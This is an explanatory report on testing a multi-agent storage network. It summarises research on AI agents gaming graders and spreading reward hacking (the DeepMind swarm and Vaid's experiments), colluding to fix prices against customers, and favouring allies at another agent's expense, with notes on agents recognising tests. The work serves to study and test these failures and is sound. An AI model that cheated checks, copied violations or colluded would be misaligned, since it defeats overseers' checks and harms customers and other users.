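For copies of one model, ρ was about 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents. Adding more barely helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ for any N. In mixtures of four model families, ρ fell to 0.40 and ten agents were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The questions were chosen to expose common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations, and larger models could give different results.

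Suppose two storage auditors each miss 20% of deceptions. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given deception is 4%. That chance rises to about 10% if the correlation between their errors is 0.40, and to about 15% if it is 0.70.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so the problem may not go away as models improve. The designer should test candidate auditors on the same planted failures and measure how often they miss the same ones.

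### Cheating in a swarm of mathematicians

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents were told not to cheat and warned that any dishonest proof would be rejected. A program graded the proofs and added those it accepted to a library that all the agents could read.

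Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grading program, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The method spread through the library and later through messages between agents.

| Conduct | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
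| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The rules of the game help explain why some agents changed their minds. Each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so the honest agents ran out of problems while they were still working. Some agents also saw dishonest proofs pass without penalty and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff.

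The objectors warned others, filed bug reports, proposed repairs and in one case went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents had no way to dispute a result, remove a false proof or penalise anyone. Their complaints went to an unmonitored address, and the researchers read them only afterwards.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, and that the channels that spread it also let other agents discover it. Closing the library would have slowed the spread but also deprived the agents that objected of their evidence.

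The storage network has a similar weakness. If 24% of a group of 25 agents objected to a bad practice, those six agents would be two short of the eight signatures needed to cut off an offender. The designer could let fewer agents suspend the disputed rewards until an outside audit. Up to seven members of a group may be Byzantine and could abuse this power, so a suspension should be short and never block an owner from recovering files.

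### How rule-breaking spreads

The DeepMind study can't separate the influence of other agents from the temptation they all faced. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment.

The agents wrote code for problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules required them to report such a problem and forbade them to get around the test. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents broke the rule when they worked alone.

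In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted violation broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of exposure, because a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates. When Vaid controlled what was in the record, adding one accepted violation raised rule-breaking from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was higher than 4% partly because agents read in the record that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which was enough on its own to make many of them cheat.

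Separate experiments with the same model tested whether a correction or a warning would help:

| What the agent saw | Agents that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| An accepted violation | 96% |
| An accepted violation, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A violation that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted violation, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
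| A violation with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

Catching a violation does not undo its influence on agents that can still see it. Warnings work much better before the system approves the work than after. They also have to appear where agents will notice them, since a message in the team's chat reduced cheating but a note in the shared record did not.

Vaid then placed one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. No work carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, rule-breaking rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a test that used only that problem would not have shown the spread.

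Other models responded differently. One accepted violation raised rule-breaking from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a violation.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a much smaller average effect in a similar experiment with 420 teams and seven models. The other agents cheated 66.2% of the time when a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated, 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent, and 55.7% when the teammate announced that it had reported the problem.

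The models behind these averages differed widely. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. The teammate's message also gave agents less to copy than Vaid's record did, because each agent had a different task and never saw the teammate's code. An accepted solution to the same problem gives an agent a method and a reason to think it is allowed.

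Spread is easier to prevent when it requires agents to abandon their own work. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) prompted one agent in a team of six to convert the others to an idea, such as a devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI. Harmful ideas took hold in some models but not others, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. The researchers judge the risk real but currently limited. A forbidden shortcut is harder to stop because it helps agents finish their work.

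Systems that choose agents for tasks can also come to favour those that cheat, as Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The storage index could do this if it recommended the partners that report the most successful checks. It should count a check only after independent confirmation, and publish penalties without a working example of the offence.

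### Cooperation that harms outsiders

A group of agents can also pass every test of cooperation while harming people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny.

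If the storage agents sold spare space to the public, a tester could not tell from their profits whether they had served customers well or fixed the price. A test therefore has to measure what customers pay and compare it with a benchmark for the competitive price, because competing agents can also charge equal prices.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers. They ran their agents on open-weight DeepSeek models and instructed "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period.

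| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing large and small models did not break up the collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Five sellers came close to competing in these experiments, but Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, so no single number of sellers prevents collusion among every model's agents.

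The way the owner connects a model to the market also affects prices. In the experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. A test therefore has to include the memory, data and schedule that the agents will use, as well as the model and prompt.

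Agents that cooperate may harm another member of the network. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents compete for 20 hours of cheap computing time when they needed 30 between them. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other until they had used up the cheap hours, and the second could not finish its job. A fee of $80 per promotion made this less common. An average across all three agents would have hidden the second agent's loss.

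### A test plan for the storage network

The first decision is which agents to put together. The storage network's designer could start with these populations:

| Population | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| 100 copies of one model with the default software | Shared errors and sudden surges of requests |
| Several models, in the proportions that owners are likely to use | Misunderstandings between models |
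| The same mixture, with 1, 10 or 40 agents told to maximise their own results | Whether defection pays, and whether it spreads |
| Ten agents with one owner among 90 independent ones | Collusion and false endorsements |
| A mixture that includes agents scripted to lie, stay silent or break rules | Whether honest agents can expose them and still recover their files |

Mixed groups need their own tests because results for single models may not carry over. An honest teammate reduced cheating in the main experiment of Ozer and colleagues, but not in 60 teams that combined models from different companies.

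The designer should change one feature at a time, starting with the ones that affect incentives, which are the audit rate, the size of the bond, and whether agents know when the network will close. Next come features that let behavior spread between agents, such as what they can see of each other's work and whether they can talk privately. The designer should also reword the prompts without changing their meaning, to see how much the results depend on the wording. Some tests should use the full 100 agents, since a queue that works for ten may fail with a hundred.

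The main measure is whether owners can recover their files, and the test should check this by recovering them. The designer should also record each agent's payoff, to see whether defectors earn more than cooperators, and count the honest agents that lose bonds. To measure whether violations spread, the test can show a planted violation to a random half of the groups and compare what the agents in each half do next. The designer should record outsiders' losses separately.

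The designer should compare each result with what the same agents score without bonds or audits, as a lower benchmark, and with the 2 per round that each agent gets when everyone stores, as an upper one. The designer can then let higher-scoring agents replace the others, as in CoopEval, to see whether cooperation survives when owners switch models.

Tests with few runs are easy to misread. Huang and colleagues ran a pricing game five times under each of three prompts and saw collusion in one, none and three of the runs, respectively. The difference between none and three could be chance. If the prompt made no difference, three collusive runs split between two prompts with five runs each would all fall under the same prompt one time in six. Five runs can also miss a common failure, since one that occurs in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

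If no failure appears in n runs, the designer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs lose a file therefore takes about 300 runs without a loss. Comparing two versions of the protocol can take fewer runs. If one fails in 30% of runs and the other in 10%, about 60 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These numbers count whole runs, because agents in the same run influence each other. By the formula for correlated errors, 40 runs of 25 agents each would provide only about 94 independent observations rather than 1,000 if the correlation within a run were 0.40. Ozer and colleagues analysed individual agents but allowed for this influence by repeatedly redrawing whole teams from their data to calculate the margins of error.

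Hundreds of runs can be affordable. Ozer and colleagues spent $51 on model fees for the 1,260 agents in their main experiment, or about 4 cents per agent. At that price, 300 runs with 100 agents each would cost about $1,200, although storage agents would have to work longer than those agents did.

A short pilot should come first, to check that the test works. In Ozer and colleagues' first pilot, 36 agents submitted their work without reading the teammate's message. Without a correction, the researchers might have concluded that the message could not influence those agents.

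The designer should set the number of runs and the standard for passing before the main test starts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns against optional stopping, which means ending an experiment when the results look right. Checking after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first apparently significant difference raises the risk of a false finding from 5% to about 14%.

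The designer can stop testing early only if an agent acts outside the test environment or a failure already rules out a pass. After such a failure, the designer should repair the protocol and restart the count. Adding runs until the old failure looks rare enough would defeat the purpose of the standard.

### From the test to the real network

A simulation is better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing that it won't. If real models running the real software flood a queue, the designer has found a fault. If they don't, the test may have been too short, too simple or too small to expose one.

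Simulated people are one source of error. Researchers often use a language model to play the customer an agent serves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 real users and finds that the simulators make agents look more successful than they are. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites another study in which simulated customers led researchers to overestimate agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. The storage test can use the same models as the real network, but its designers still have to guess how owners will write prompts and respond to losses.

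Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. One of the objectors in the DeepMind study guessed that the problems were there to test its honesty, and Perrault and Wilder found similar remarks in the credit experiment. The designer can make a test less obvious by using ordinary file names, realistic delays and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

Rankings of models don't transfer reliably between experiments either. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a violation in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two results involve different versions and tasks. If a designer admitted only the models that did well in one experiment, those models could still do worse in another.

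Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic tests in isolation, then to a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally to full use with monitoring. Before each move, the evidence from the current stage should agree with the evidence from the one before. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. The designer should multiply the upper limit of the estimate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper limit is about 1%, so a designer using a factor of 5 would plan for failures in up to 5% of runs. The factor is a judgement, which the pilot can help to correct.

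A pilot of the storage network might involve 20 owners who keep another copy of every file elsewhere. The pilot should include a period without help from supervisors, who could hide problems by settling disputes that the agents would otherwise have to settle themselves. The network can then grow by one group of 25 at a time.

Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that control all their agents, and point out that even a reworded prompt or a new tool effectively creates a different agent. In the storage network, any owner can make such a change overnight. The designer can rerun a short set of tests whenever a popular model is updated, and keep planting failures in the live network to see whether auditors still catch them. If recoveries start to fail, the network should stop accepting new files but keep returning those it already stores.
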